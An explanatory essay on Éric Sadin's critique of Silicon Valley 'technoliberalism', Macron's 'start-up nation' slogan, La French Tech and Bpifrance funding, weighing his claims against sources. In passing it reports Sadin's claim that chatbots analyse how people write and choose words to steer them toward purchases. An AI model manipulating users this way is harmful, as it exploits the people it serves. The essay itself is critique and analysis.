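# Éric Sadin's critique of the "start-up nation" and of French technology policy under Macron

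## Sadin, Macron and the "start-up nation"

Éric Sadin is a French essayist and philosopher who writes about how digital technology affects people's judgement, work and politics. In books and interviews from the second half of the 2010s, he argued that France's governing class had adopted Silicon Valley's way of doing business and, with it, Silicon Valley's idea of what a human being is. Emmanuel Macron, economy minister from 2014 to 2016 and president since May 2017, became an obvious target for this argument when he called on France to become a "start-up nation". The French technology press still used the label in June 2026 to take stock of his decade in power, for example in Maddyness' *VivaTech* (2026), an article on his last appearance as president at VivaTech, the annual technology fair in Paris.

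Sadin's main book on the subject appeared in 2016, before Macron's first recorded use of the phrase "start-up nation" in April 2017, so it could not have been a reply to his slogan.

### Sadin's books and articles

Sadin wrote about surveillance and prediction well before he wrote about French politics. According to CCCB Lab's *Éric Sadin*, a biographical note from a cultural centre in Barcelona, he published *Surveillance globale*, on new forms of control, in 2009 and *La Société de l'anticipation* in 2011. A 2013 book on "augmented humanity" won him a prize for the most influential essay on the digital world. He teaches and does research in several cities and writes regularly for *Le Monde*, *Libération*, *Les Inrockuptibles* and the German weekly *Die Zeit*.

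Sadin criticises Silicon Valley in three books. *La Vie algorithmique* ("Algorithmic Life", 2015) is about the spread of data collection through daily life. The most relevant here is *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016), whose title combines "silicon" and "colonisation". In it Sadin describes "technoliberalism", his name for a stage of capitalism that seeks profit from every part of life by recording and steering behaviour, and he claims that countries import the model voluntarily.

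CCCB Lab appears to date that second book to 2015. The later year is right, since *World Siliconization*, an English extract from the book, cites a newspaper article of 5 January 2016.

Two years later, Sadin (2018) took up artificial intelligence in *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle*, whose subtitle translates as "anatomy of a radical antihumanism". He deplores a general obsession with AI, which he thinks is coming to direct human affairs at the expense of each person's freedom to judge and act. He calls instead for forms of reasoning that start from human plurality and the uncertainty of life. Libération (2025), which interviewed him about a newer book on generative AI, noted that some people see him as a prophet of doom and others as an exceptionally clear-sighted whistleblower.

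### Start-ups and the Israeli model

A start-up is a young company, usually in technology, whose founders build it to grow very fast on investors' money. The word describes a phase more than a type of firm. *Portrait de la France en startup*, the sociologist Alexandre's 2020 review of a book by the political scientist Denis Lacorne, describes the usual cycle of launch, growth, late stage and "exit", all within a few years and monitored by venture capitalists, who specialise in investing in such companies. Most start-ups never reach an exit. According to an estimate in Annales des Mines, a French engineering and industry journal, 60 to 90 per cent do not survive five years. About three-quarters of exits are sales to another company, and the rest are sales to a buyout fund or stock-market listings.

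Investors accept these odds because the profits from a few successful companies cover the losses on the rest. One person interviewed by Lacorne said that 3 per cent of deals produce 80 per cent of venture-capital profits. A fund can rely on this pattern because it makes many investments. It is less clear how the model would apply to a country, which cannot be sold and cannot write off most of its parts.

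Israel was the first country to be called a "start-up nation". Champenois, Saurier and Béliard (2025), in *‘Start-Up Nation’*, a study of how the phrase travelled through French politics, newspapers and scholarship, note that Israeli politicians and media have used it since the 1990s. The phrase is often credited to Dan Senor, a political adviser, and Saul Singer, a journalist, who made it the title of their 2009 book on Israel's "economic miracle". By the end of the 2000s, Alexandre writes, more than sixty Israeli companies were listed on Nasdaq, the American technology exchange. The Israeli state contributed greatly to this by investing heavily in higher education, funding research in fields such as cybersecurity and mapping, lending to young companies on easy terms, and working to maintain ties with Israeli engineers in the United States.

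A French economy minister, almost certainly Macron in 2015, visited Tel Aviv one September with a delegation of about fifty companies, elite colleges and public bodies, according to the trade magazine Le Moci. The heads of Bpifrance and of La French Tech's central office also went. The programme included a plan for a French Tech "hub" in the city, and the magazine already used "start-up nation" as a nickname for Israel.

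### La French Tech and Bpifrance under Hollande

Those two bodies were the core of French start-up policy, and both date from the presidency of François Hollande (Socialist, 2012–2017). According to Alexandre, Lacorne traces the ambition behind them to Charles de Gaulle, who backed the French computer maker Bull against IBM, and to Georges Pompidou, who came away from northern California impressed by its engineers. Hollande's government took up this ambition early. On 29 April 2013, Fleur Pellerin, the junior minister for small firms, innovation and the digital economy, opened a national consultation of entrepreneurs, employers' organisations and unions at the Élysée, the presidential palace. She presented it as a way to restore confidence between government and business (Pellerin, 2013, *Assises de l’entrepreneuriat*).

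Pellerin was also the first to champion La French Tech, the state's label and support programme for start-ups. Alexandre describes it as a cobbled-together public policy that does not go by that name, and says its two main instruments are the label and a set of support funds. It has never been a single policy with a budget line and a statute. Lacorne says it was first meant to make people, especially political leaders, more receptive to entrepreneurs in a country where big listed companies dominate the economy.

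Bpifrance, the public investment bank that the state created in 2012, supplies much of the money, to start-ups and to other firms. It funds innovation through grants, loans and repayable advances. Sadin puts its support for start-ups and French Tech companies at 600 million euros at its creation and 1.4 billion a year by 2016 (the English extract has "million" for the second figure, plainly a slip). The French government's *Soutenir nos entreprises innovantes* (2018) gives a similar figure for 2017, when Bpifrance provided 1.3 billion euros of innovation support to more than 4,000 companies, an average of at most about 325,000 euros each. French start-ups raised 2.6 billion euros from investors that year, twice Bpifrance's innovation support, not all of which went to start-ups.

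VivaTech, the technology fair where Macron gave his best-known speech on the subject, also dates from this period. The advertising company Publicis Groupe ran it with the newspaper group Les Echos. Publicis Groupe (2017) announced that year's fair at the Élysée on 21 February, with Hollande present, and credited his government's policies with making an event of that size possible.

This was the situation in France when Sadin wrote *La Silicolonisation du monde*. In the extract, he attacks La French Tech by name as a case of a country colonising itself. The only French official he quotes is Paul-François Fournier of Bpifrance, on the need to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does. He names no minister there, and instead blames the "political class" as a whole and a consensus between left and right.

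Macron was part of that class. He was economy minister for two years under Hollande, and the newspaper La Tribune (2015) reported that he encouraged young entrepreneurs to want to become billionaires. Readers can therefore reasonably see Macron in the 2016 book, but as one member of a government whose policy Sadin opposed, not yet as a candidate with a slogan.

### Macron's four speeches

Macron rarely used the phrase "start-up nation" in his official speeches, although it is closely associated with him. Champenois and colleagues searched those speeches on Vie publique, the French state's public-information site, in June 2019. Of the 511 results, 63 mentioned start-ups, and four of them contained a total of fourteen uses of "start-up nation" or its French equivalent, *nation des start-up*. The count excludes interviews and social media.

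| Date | Occasion | Uses | What the phrase refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2017 | Close of the second Start-up Summit, ten days before the first round of the presidential election | 10 | What France should become |
| 15 June 2017 | VivaTech, a month after Macron took office | 2 | What France should become |
| 5 June 2018 | Opening of a France-Israel cultural season in Paris | 1 | Israel |
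| 23 January 2019 | Visit of the Israeli president, Reuven Rivlin | 1 | Israel |

The phrase was not even his own choice in April 2017. Macron told the organisers that they had picked it as the title of their day, "in a nod to what Israel has achieved". He then spent much of the speech defining it. A start-up nation encourages start-ups to innovate, he said; it "liberates" work and supports entrepreneurs; and everyone in it can imagine creating a start-up one day. He gave France five years to get there, called the change "very deeply cultural", and wanted to carry it on to the European level. Little of this was new in his campaign. Macron (2017), in *Programme*, the platform he had put out in March, already had a chapter on freeing work and the spirit of enterprise. (Champenois and colleagues have him first announcing his candidacy at the April summit, which the March platform shows to be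 a mistake.)

Sources disagree on when Macron said that everyone should be able to imagine creating a start-up. Alexandre places the remark in late June 2017, at the opening of Station F, a very large start-up campus in Paris. Champenois and colleagues date it to 13 April. Their date is more reliable because they worked from the official texts and did not find the phrase in any speech at Station F. Alexandre also quotes a second sentence directly after the first, in which Macron says he wants France to be a "start-up nation". Macron said something very similar at VivaTech on 15 June, so Alexandre's quotation may combine words from two occasions. Sadin's book was published before all three dates.

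Macron was president by the time of VivaTech and had measures to announce. He spoke to an international audience for about half an hour in French and saved "start-up nation", in English, for a three-minute closing passage. He set France two different goals, to work "with and for start-ups" and to be a nation that "thinks and moves like a start-up".

The first half is fairly familiar economic policy. Macron wanted to make it simpler to start a company and promised support through the tax system. VOA's *Macron* (2017) reported that he repeated his plan to reform labour law. He said France had plenty of start-ups and now needed "unicorns", technology companies worth more than a billion dollars. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, he complained that French firms had to deal with 27 sets of European rules, which put them at a disadvantage from the start against American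 or Chinese rivals.

The second half concerns how a country thinks and how its state works. According to Crowdfund Insider's *France to be an Inclusive and Open Startup Nation says President Macron*, Macron asked for a change of mindset and a state that would act as a platform, and told the entrepreneurs in the hall that they could bring about change that no president or government could. This makes the start-up a model for public life, not just a kind of company. Sadin's criticism of the "start-up spirit" is mostly directed at this idea.

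Two measures accompanied the speech. One was a 10-billion-euro innovation fund that Bpifrance was to manage. The Innovator (2017) reported that it would invest in start-ups of all kinds. The other was the French Tech Visa, which Charlton (2017), in *Macron woos tech world, pledges French 'startup nation'*, described as a fast-track residence permit valid for four years. The Forward's *French Pres. Macron Wants France To Be A ‘Start-Up Nation’* added that the visa covered entrepreneurs' families.

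The visa predated Macron's presidency. In a written question to the government dated 18 April 2017, the Socialist deputy Barbier (2017) listed it among the measures already in place for entrepreneurs, employees and investors from abroad. Macron launched it with far more publicity than his predecessor had, but he inherited it, along with the label in its name and the bank that was to run his fund. In June 2018 his government announced a further fund, French Tech Seed, with 400 million euros of state money for technology start-ups at the earliest stage (French government, 2018).

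Macron used the phrase again that same month, this time in its original sense, as a name for Israel. He was opening the France-Israel season with Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu at an exhibition on seventy years of Israeli innovation at the Grand Palais in Paris, according to the Israeli Prime Minister's Office's *PM Netanyahu and French President Macron attend gala event* (2018). Macron said the season would be the meeting of the "start-up nation" and "French Tech", with "French Tech" standing for France. He made the same distinction when he received Rivlin in January 2019 and looked back on a season of some 400 events and nearly 900,000 spectators.

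According to this record, Macron presented the "start-up nation" as a goal for France in two official speeches, nine weeks apart, and in no others up to mid-2019. French newspapers kept applying the term to him and his presidency, increasingly as an insult.

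## Technoliberalism: what Sadin says the Silicon Valley model is

Sadin predicted in Libération on 20 October 2016 that companies would put sensors on every surface, from bodies and homes to cars and workplaces. The resulting record of behaviour would let them build an "industry of life" that made money from "the slightest of our gestures". The Fédération CGT des Sociétés d’Etudes, a French trade-union federation that covers software firms, reprinted the passage in a newsletter under the heading "Techno-libéralisme".

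Sadin defined technoliberalism more precisely in a June 2017 interview with the Argentine newspaper Río Negro, republished in Portuguese by IHU Unisinos (2017), a Brazilian university institute. He said that companies, with Google among the leaders, seek "the integral monetisation of life" through complete knowledge of how people behave. This stage of capitalism began roughly in 2007, when, according to Pizarro Contreras (2021) in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*, a scholarly summary of his work, the economy of apps and personal data began with the smartphone.

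### Neoliberalism and complaints about Big Tech

In lectures of 1978–79, the philosopher Michel Foucault described neoliberalism as a way of governing people. As Ayala-Colqui explains in *La apuesta política de Silicon Valley* (2022), the market takes over from the state, competition from exchange, and each person becomes an "entrepreneur of the self". A neoliberal company competes for customers who still make their own decisions, even when their circumstances put them under heavy pressure. On Sadin's definition, a technoliberal company has studied its customers closely enough to make a suggestion when they will probably take it.

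Ayala-Colqui doubts that technoliberalism differs much from neoliberalism. The anthropologist Thomas Malaby had already used "techno-liberalism" in 2009, in a study of the company behind the virtual world Second Life, and Adam Fish later adopted the term. In Ayala-Colqui's view, they and Sadin only update neoliberalism with new technology, and none of them analyses class. He proposes "cyber-liberalism" instead, for a market in which algorithms monitor and shape every detail of conduct. Sadin had already described something so similar that the complaint about novelty is weak. The complaint about class is better founded. Sadin does write about couriers, call-centre staff and badly paid "click workers", but he usually writes about a "we" that includes shareholders.

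Sadin also distances himself from the usual criticism of large technology firms, which is that they hold monopolies, make their products addictive and spoiled an internet that began as a free space. In *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, the Spanish edition of his latest book, Sadin (2026) calls the last of these claims quite wrong. He thinks these critics assume that without such abuses we would live in nearly the best of possible worlds. His own objection would still apply if Google were broken up, since a hundred small companies could record and steer people just as well.

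Sadin has not always been consistent about this. In January 2018 he gave the Argentine newspaper Clarín an account close to the one he now rejects, in an interview that IHU Unisinos (2018) republished. He said people had once expected connected computers to bring a more democratic and decentralised society, but had underestimated how easily commerce could take the system over. Technicians and engineers, he said, had then carried out a rhetorical and ideological "coup d'état".

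### From recorded behaviour to politics

Sadin's argument starts with what companies want to know, which goes beyond purchases and searches. He told Río Negro that the industry was also after emotional states, and gave the example of Beyond Verbal, an Israeli firm that offered psychological information about strangers through a smartphone.

Companies then use this knowledge to sell things and to influence what people do. In *La inteligencia artificial*, another extract from the 2016 book, Sadin (2019) gives the example of Google's driverless car. He expected the car, which was not on sale, to analyse passengers' faces, physical state and conversation, and to suggest stopping at a pharmacy if they seemed tired, or at a restaurant that suited their profile.

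Sadin thinks a view of human beings as faulty lies behind Silicon Valley's selling. He quotes Chris Urmson, then head of Google's car project, who said that its cars are never "tired, irritable or distracted", and Sergey Brin, then president of Google's parent company, who said that people have many limits, such as inattention. Sadin calls this outlook a "radical antihumanism" that rejects people as they are and treats society only as something to optimise. He means that people lose their standing as the ones who judge and act. He dismisses the fear that machines will exterminate people as fantasy.

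This is a broad conclusion to draw from remarks about driving. Drivers do get distracted, and accident figures can show whether a machine drives more safely. Someone can accept that it does and still think that people should choose their own jobs, friends and governments. The general doctrine, that God left creation unfinished and that humans are the mistake in it, is Sadin's own paraphrase. He attributed it to Silicon Valley in 2017 and to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, in 2020.

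Sadin finally extends his argument from markets to politics. If systems make better decisions than people do, there is less reason to let people argue about how to live together. In the extract on "siliconization", he describes two losses as "dispossession", a word he borrows from his reading of Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist who wrote about colonial rule. People lose their collective power to deliberate, because politicians and industrialists present the change as inevitable and rush it through. They also lose the autonomy of their own judgement, because the model depends on neutralising free and spontaneous decisions. Sadin considers the loss of judgement the more decisive.

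The political conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. Even if a company thinks poorly of its customers and wants to know everything about them and steer them, a parliament could still forbid it to do so. Sadin also needs to show that people mostly do what the systems suggest and that governments side with the companies. He supports the first claim with examples, but doesn't measure how often people ignore the advice. He supports the second with a separate argument about politicians who import the model. He also seems to have wavered on how much politics can still do. In 2018 he wanted to mobilise "society and the laws" against these systems, which makes sense only if collective deliberation still works, but his 2025 book has a chapter called "The great illusion of regulation".

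### The example of state schools

One of Sadin's complaints in the Río Negro interview illustrates both losses. He objected to the digitisation of state schools without prior impact studies and through direct contracts with companies such as IBM. He said the purpose was to turn teachers into platforms and pupils into "reactive devices".

Sadin named no country or programme, so this example is imaginary. Suppose an education ministry buys tablets with exercise software for all its secondary schools. The software logs every answer and how long each pupil took. It uses the log to pick the next exercise, and the supplier uses it to sell the ministry an upgrade. The supplier claims that the software catches what a teacher with thirty pupils misses. After a few years, the supplier's program sets the order and pace in which children learn algebra, which used to be set by teachers and a curriculum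 open to public debate.

The ministry has said that schools must keep up with the times. It commissioned no study, so parents and unions have no evidence to support an objection, and collective deliberation never begins. Teachers stop deciding what the class needs next, and pupils stop working out for themselves what they have not understood.

Publishing an impact study before signing the contract would meet Sadin's modest complaint about deliberation, but it would probably not satisfy him about judgement. He holds that learning has a slower rhythm than algorithmic systems do, and better test results would not refute that. His evidence on schools is thin, though. When Clarín's interviewer asked whether California's most expensive schools have almost no computers in class, he said this was of course true, because the people who make these systems know what they are, but this shows at most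 what some rich parents prefer.

His account of schools has become more pessimistic since generative AI arrived. In October 2025 he told Libération that teachers no longer saw the point of their work and that large numbers of pupils had given up writing. *Si existe, Dios debería castigarnos haciendo desaparecer los smartphones por 24 horas* (Fernández Irusta, 2026) reports that in Buenos Aires in November 2026 he also blamed adults, attacking a generation that "abandons its children" to generative AI.

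### AI as an authority

Sadin's 2018 book, *L'intelligence artificielle ou L'enjeu du siècle*, describes a stronger form of steering. In an interview with the Argentine newspaper Página/12, republished by IHU Unisinos (2020), he said that digital systems stored, indexed and handled information until about 2010. Since then, he said, they have also assessed situations and told people what is true, as the navigation app Waze does when it picks the best route. Sadin compares this to religious truth, which comes with a demand for obedience. He says this is the first time a technology has had the power to give orders.

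He sorts these orders by their force:

| Level | Sadin's examples |
|---|---|
| Inciting | Phone apps and voice assistants that recommend a place or a product |
| Imperative | Software that selects job candidates or decides on a bank loan |
| Coercive | Amazon's systems, whose signals tell workers what to do |

Speed adds to the effect. Sadin calls it "kairos power", after the Greek word for the right moment. *Anatomía de un antihumanismo radical*, a review of the book, explains the term as AI responding to events so quickly that people have no room to act differently or object.

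The word "order" is too broad here. A driver who ignores Waze may lose ten minutes, but a loan applicant cannot ignore the bank's decision. Banks refused loans long before they had algorithms, and the new problem is whether anyone can explain or reverse the refusal. At Amazon, the employer enforces the order because it can dismiss people. Sadin better explains why people comply even when nobody forces them. In a passage of the book that IHU Unisinos (2020) reproduced that September, he writes that we expect processors to free us from the burden of having to commit ourselves at every moment, and so from our responsibility.

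### Passivity and determinism

In *Leyendo a Sadin. Segundo round*, Ramón Besonías (2026), a teacher who writes a Spanish-language newsletter, finds "a certain determinism" in Sadin's latest book, which he thinks casts people as passive victims. He says Sadin forgets what technical progress did for medicine, hygiene, food and work. Without it, he argues, a Sadin from a working-class family might now be spending twelve hours a day down a mine instead of writing philosophy. Besonías thinks every tool brings both a gain and a loss, and that believing the outcome is inevitable only paralyses the will. His own pupils, he reports, stare at their phones but pay attention when a lesson is good.

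Sadin answers the point about passivity in *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, where he describes people as accomplices more than victims. Since the early twentieth century, he writes, they have kept to a "tacit contract", giving up some of their own capacities in return for modern comforts. He had made the same point in 2017, when he spoke of a "guilty innocence" shared by everyone. He also acknowledges some of the gains, such as better housing, paid holidays and public services, but says much less about medicine. In the 2016 book he presents IBM's Watson, a system for analysing patients' records, as a rival to doctors, without asking whether patients did better with it.

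The charge of determinism is harder to answer. Sadin does not believe that technology had to take this form. He told Río Negro that he opposed one course of technological development, not technology itself, and that engineers could recover their responsibility for what they invent. Pizarro Contreras also reads him as saying that this kind of technology rests on an ideology and on corporate appetite, and was not inevitable. But in his latest book, Sadin writes that once people begin to give up their faculties, "the process becomes irreversible", except at the margins, where a few determined people or groups resist.

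These two positions are compatible, because a society could freely choose a path and then find that it cannot turn back. The problem is how Sadin explains the choice. He opens the book with a fable about nightingales that stop singing once machines can sing for them, and he says technoliberalism works on the weak point of "our lazy nature". If laziness is in our nature, the choice was hardly free. Sadin also comes close to the view he attributes to Silicon Valley, that the fault lies in human beings.

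### The coalition of four interests

By October 2025 some critics of the technology industry were using the word "technofascism". In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, an interview about Donald Trump's second term, Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) apply it to a convergence between reactionaries and technology evangelists. The two groups share few principles but have common enemies, including democratic institutions and international law.

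Sadin told Libération that the label was staggeringly simplistic. He said fascism is a century old and requires authoritarian rule and the imposition of a single order. He called it childish to point only at the "big bad wolves" of tech, and he sees a coalition of four interests instead. Technology companies build the systems for profit, and politicians support them because they see digital innovation as the bright future of capitalism. Businesses and public institutions use the systems to cut costs. Billions of individuals get an easier life and endless entertainment.

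His objection works against the claim that a few billionaires are imposing their will on everyone else, but less well against Hadjadji and Tesquet, who also describe a coalition, though a narrower and more openly political one.

The four-part version also changes Sadin's theory by making users partners in the model, which in 2016 he saw as spread mainly by its promoters and the political class. That helps him against Besonías, but it makes "dispossession" harder to defend. If billions of people take part because they gain something, Sadin has to show that they lose more than they realise. For generative AI, he argues that people lose practice in writing and thinking, and that they are steered in a new way he calls "linguistic capitalism", in which chatbots analyse how a person writes and choose the words most likely to lead to a purchase.

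Sadin still thinks people can act. He organised a "counter-summit" in Paris in February 2025, while France was hosting a world summit on AI, according to his publisher L'Échappée's notice for his book *Le désert de nous-mêmes* (2025). He told Libération that the day drew a crowd but the momentum then collapsed, so he ended the book with seven demands and seven kinds of action. In 2017 he had said human judgement and deliberation had less than a generation left. In 2025 he gave people "two or three years" to make themselves heard, which puts his deadline in 2027 or 2028.

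## Self-colonisation: how Sadin says France imported the model

In *La Silicolonisation du monde*, Sadin calls the spread of the Silicon Valley model "self-colonisation" because countries import it voluntarily. Colonial powers, by the definition he starts from, seized territory by force, imposed their own order on the existing one, and used the land and its people to enrich themselves. Nobody forced France, for example, to open start-up incubators. In his view, countries adopt the model because their own leaders believe it is valid everywhere and judge the health of an economy by it.

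Sadin notes that colonial rule met either fierce resistance or cooperation from people who hoped to gain by it. The old colonies therefore had willing helpers too, so the contrast with self-colonisation is less sharp than it looks.

### Promoters and politicians

Sadin describes two forces that work together. The first is the promoters who preach what he calls the "silicon bible". He lists industrialists, most economists, universities and elite colleges, forecasting agencies, think tanks, lobbyists, management theorists and the magazines that put start-up founders on their covers. They preach at TED talks and trade conferences, where speakers offer their own experience as proof.

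The other force, which Sadin considers the central one, is the political class. He sees a "social-liberal consensus" between centre-left and centre-right, mainly in democracies. He writes that elected politicians and senior officials stand in the front line with the industrialists and are building the spirit of Silicon Valley into more and more public bodies.

Sadin turns to the anthropologist Dan Sperber to explain why the ideas catch on. Sperber proposed an "epidemiology" of ideas, which would study how they spread through a population. Sadin mostly recommends such a study rather than carrying it out. He also writes that no industrial movement has ever rested so much on conjecture and so little on results. This was an odd claim in 2016, when Google and Apple had been making huge profits for years, though it better describes many young firms that depend on investors' money.

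He has better evidence for the consensus among politicians. Hollande, a Socialist, planned to meet Google's chairman and Facebook's second-in-command in California in February 2014, and to open a start-up accelerator, a programme that helps young firms grow quickly. Cuny called the visit short but highly symbolic (*Hollande fera la promo des talents de la French Tech*, 2014). According to Alexandre, Hollande's conservative predecessor, Nicolas Sarkozy, had also tried to promote "national champions".

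But in 2012, at the start of Hollande's term, entrepreneurs rebelled against his tax plans under the name of "pigeons", French slang for people who are easily fleeced. The technology consultant Olivier Ezratty writes in his 2018 history, *Comment faire évoluer la French Tech ?*, that the government began work on what became La French Tech partly to find a way out of this dispute. Sadin's list does include lobbyists, but a government could want to calm angry taxpayers without being fascinated by California.

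### From fascination to a label

Sadin says admiration for the model turned into policy in the mid-2000s. Countries began to build their own "valleys", with business parks and with incubators that house and advise new companies. Public bodies and private firms usually ran them together. National or local governments subsidised them, and expert committees sometimes awarded a label marking the project as a national cause. His French example is La French Tech.

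The programme's own documents support much of this. La French Tech's *Le label Métropole French Tech* (2014), a press kit, states the aim of turning France into "a vast start-up accelerator". The state set aside 200 million euros to invest in private accelerators and 15 million for promotion abroad. The label itself brought no money, but fifteen urban areas still applied for it, which fits the eagerness Sadin describes. Officials visited thirteen of them, and nine won the label. By 2026 the network had grown to 19 "capitals" and 28 "communities" within France, according to La French Tech (2026).

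Sadin is wrong about who awarded the labels, but the correction helps his case. Axelle Lemaire, the junior minister for digital affairs, made the decision herself, on the advice of officials and public bodies including Bpifrance. In her preface to the press kit, she praised "conquering" entrepreneurs who shake up the economic order and named Macron, then economy minister, as her partner in encouraging the local projects.

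Sadin spends longer on the logo, a red cockerel. He thinks it looks as if it was made with 1990s graphics software, stiff and ungainly, staring into space. He wonders whether choosing such a modest bird is an unconscious admission that France cannot really rival Silicon Valley, which he pictures as an eagle. He writes that the cockerel will never become an eagle, and that the eagle always "devours its flesh and its soul".

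This is good satire but poor evidence, since the logo may look dated only because its designer was in a hurry. If the eagle does eat the cockerel, successful French start-ups should tend to end up under American ownership. Counting how many do would test this, but Sadin gives no count.

### Bpifrance's money

Sadin bases his account of the attitude behind the policy on one sentence from Paul-François Fournier of Bpifrance, which he takes from a *Libération* article of January 2016: "It is necessary to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does." He presents it as the conviction of the whole political class, but Fournier is an unelected manager, listed as executive director for innovation in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Paul-François Fournier* (2021). The remark is also ambiguous, because people adapt to competitors as well as to models they admire.

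At that hearing, a parliamentary inquiry into digital sovereignty questioned Sadin. Official language has since moved towards sovereignty too. La Mission French Tech's *Devenir une Capitale French Tech* (2026) lists it beside competitiveness among the policies the programme serves.

The bank's own accounts roughly bear out Sadin's figures of 600 million euros in 2012 and 1.4 billion a year by 2016. Bpifrance's *Activité et résultats 2015* (2016) and Bpifrance's *Activité 2016* (2017) give these totals for innovation loans and grants:

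| Year | Innovation funding (million euros) | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 747 | 3,594 |
| 2014 | 1,091 | 4,600 |
| 2015 | 1,307 | 5,357 |
| 2016 | 1,289 | 6,041 |

Direct venture investment added 191 million in 2016 and brought the total to about 1.5 billion, so Sadin's number is close with or without it. His figure for 2012 is also plausible, because Bpifrance says its innovation aid doubled between 2012 and 2015, which implies roughly 650 million in 2012.

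Sadin is less accurate about what the money was for, since it went to innovative firms in general, not only start-ups. La French Tech's own budget was 215 million euros over five years, which Ezratty calls very modest compared with other innovation schemes. Innovation funding made up only about 5 per cent of the 24.4 billion euros that Bpifrance says it put into the economy in 2016. Most of the rest was ordinary credit and loan guarantees.

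The bank's venture portfolio was also mixed. It included Sigfox, which ran a network for connected objects and so fits Sadin's fear of sensors everywhere, but also Gensight, which develops gene therapies for eye disease, and Devialet, which makes loudspeakers.

One change at Bpifrance does look like Silicon Valley's influence. In 2015 the bank widened its definition of innovation beyond technology to include new uses, business models, management and design. Ezratty thinks France was somewhat mistaken that year to put so much faith in services that involved little technology.

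### Sadin's answers to two objections

Sadin rejects the common complaint that technology has overtaken politicians, because he thinks they are leading the process. He adds that people who make this complaint assume the enthusiasts are right and the politicians merely slow, and that it hides how much public money already supports the data economy. He has a point about the money, since a Bpifrance representative told the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale that the bank was the state's main arm for innovation.

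Still, a government can lead without understanding where it is going. In The Nation's podcast interview *France's Start-Up Nation Is a Neoliberal Hell* (2024), the journalist Nastasia Hadjadji gives the example of cryptocurrency. Bruno Le Maire, as economy minister, wanted France to become a base for the industry, and Macron took a selfie with the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance while the American justice department was investigating the company. The government was certainly leading when it courted the industry this way, but it may also have been out of its depth.

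Sadin's account also makes politicians less responsible for their decisions than he wants them to be. He proposes a mental illness, "psycho-siliconism", for Silicon Valley and those who desire it, and links it to the loss of judgement and deliberation that he calls dispossession. If leaders are ill or under a spell, they would not be fully in control of what they decide.

Sadin also answers the objection that each country reshapes what it borrows. He says that any colonisation probably allows some "local tonality", but that only the main structure matters, which here means using algorithms to steer the course of life for profit. On this view, a French incubator with French branding and the backing of a public bank would still teach its founders to profit from people's data.

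That may well be true of a given incubator, but it is too easy as a general answer, because Sadin never says which differences would be large enough to matter. He could dismiss public ownership, employment law or a ban on some uses of personal data as superficial. Unless he accepts that at least one of these would be a real departure from the model, no French policy could prove him wrong.

### Lacorne and Hadjadji on older French habits

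Denis Lacorne's *Tous milliardaires !* (2019) dates the French fascination decades earlier than Sadin, who places it in the mid-2000s. In Alexandre's review, the story begins with de Gaulle and Pompidou and continues with François Mitterrand, the Socialist president of the 1980s. Mitterrand was enthusiastic about connecting computers to the telephone network, and he had to listen to Steve Jobs criticise French education. Lacorne finds the same Californian dream in presidents of every party, which supports Sadin's claim of a consensus but weakens his chronology.

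France's ambition stayed much the same over the fifty years between these episodes, but its method moved towards California's. Under de Gaulle, the state picked one French company, Bull, to compete with an American one. La French Tech awarded its label to places and funded accelerators, but left much of the choice of companies to private investors.

Lacorne also asks whether the method can work in France. Silicon Valley grew over decades out of universities, engineers and investors, and people there value initiatives that come from below. The French state has tried to produce the same result from above, with 74 competitiveness clusters and 62 aid schemes. Lacorne judges the results mixed. France has successful companies such as BlaBlaCar and Doctolib, but nothing proves that they grew because of these measures. *Silicon Valley and Europe*, a blog that discusses the sociologist Marion Flécher's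 book on start-ups, remarks that France tried to call itself a start-up nation, which Silicon Valley never felt the need to do.

Hadjadji is as hostile to the start-up nation as Sadin, but on her account its aims were largely French and predated the borrowed language. She traces it to Colbertism, named after Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, who wanted to make France great through trade. She names Israel as the foreign model for the slogan. She also dates the dismantling of the welfare state to the 1980s and thinks Macron sped it up in the language of start-ups.

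Sadin's explanation implies that France would change course if it stopped admiring California, while Hadjadji's implies that it would carry on under another slogan. The two explanations can overlap, because French industrial policy has long included importing foreign methods. Colbert himself lured glassmakers from Venice to start a French mirror industry.

### Evidence for an import

The places French officials were watching when they designed the programme are better evidence of their aims than their speeches praising California, since ministers would make such speeches whether they wanted to copy it or beat it. According to Ezratty, Fleur Pellerin was responding in October 2012 to the publicity around Tech City, London's technology district. In January 2013 Hollande warned that other capitals were planning "digital districts" with tax breaks. Ezratty's earlier article *Les recettes de la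 French Tech* also lists Berlin, Israel, the Nordic countries and Silicon Valley as rivals.

Britain in turn borrowed from France. Ezratty says that Tech Nation, the national body that replaced Tech City in late 2017, drew heavily on La French Tech. This copying in both directions fits poorly with Sadin's account of a one-way import, although he could reply that the governments were all imitating Silicon Valley.

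The French and Californian ways of doing things also clashed over who should run La French Tech. In March 2018 the start-up association France Digitale proposed giving entrepreneurs a share in running it, and the think tank Terra Nova wanted to hand its work to a foundation managed by entrepreneurs. The digital minister, Mounir Mahjoubi, refused to make La French Tech independent, so the state kept control, in keeping with the tradition of Colbert. But the central team of about ten people included no career civil servants. Ezratty says this was deliberate, to stop the traditional administration from taking over.

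The best evidence for Sadin's thesis is how the programme measured success. The 2014 press kit counts the money start-ups raise and the firms whose sales or staff grow by more than 60 per cent. It defines a flagship success as a company that, within ten years of its creation, has more than 250 employees, has joined the stock market or has been sold for more than 100 million euros. A sale to an American buyer would qualify, although a government trying to build up French industry would have reason to treat it as a loss. Venture capitalists invest in order to make such sales. The French state had adopted their idea of success, even though most of its tools (labels, subsidies, a public bank) were familiar.

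### The word "colonisation"

Other writers have used Sadin's coinage to mean something closer to ordinary domination. Confrontations Europe's *Artificial Intelligence is Leading Us Toward New Bipolar Geopolitics* (2025) applies "silicolonization" to American control of data and of the standards for chips and software. A country can depend on the United States in this way without admiring it, since even a French government hostile to start-ups would need processors.

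In *La sommation technologique*, Regnauld (2026) objects to the term American technological "colonisation" because it suggests that the problem comes from elsewhere. He recalls the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, attacked European regulation. The day before, Macron had announced 109 billion euros, mostly private money, for new data centres in France. Regnauld thinks the dramatic confrontation hid a basic agreement on digitising everything. Sadin avoids much of this objection by speaking of "self-colonisation", which places the responsibility on French leaders.

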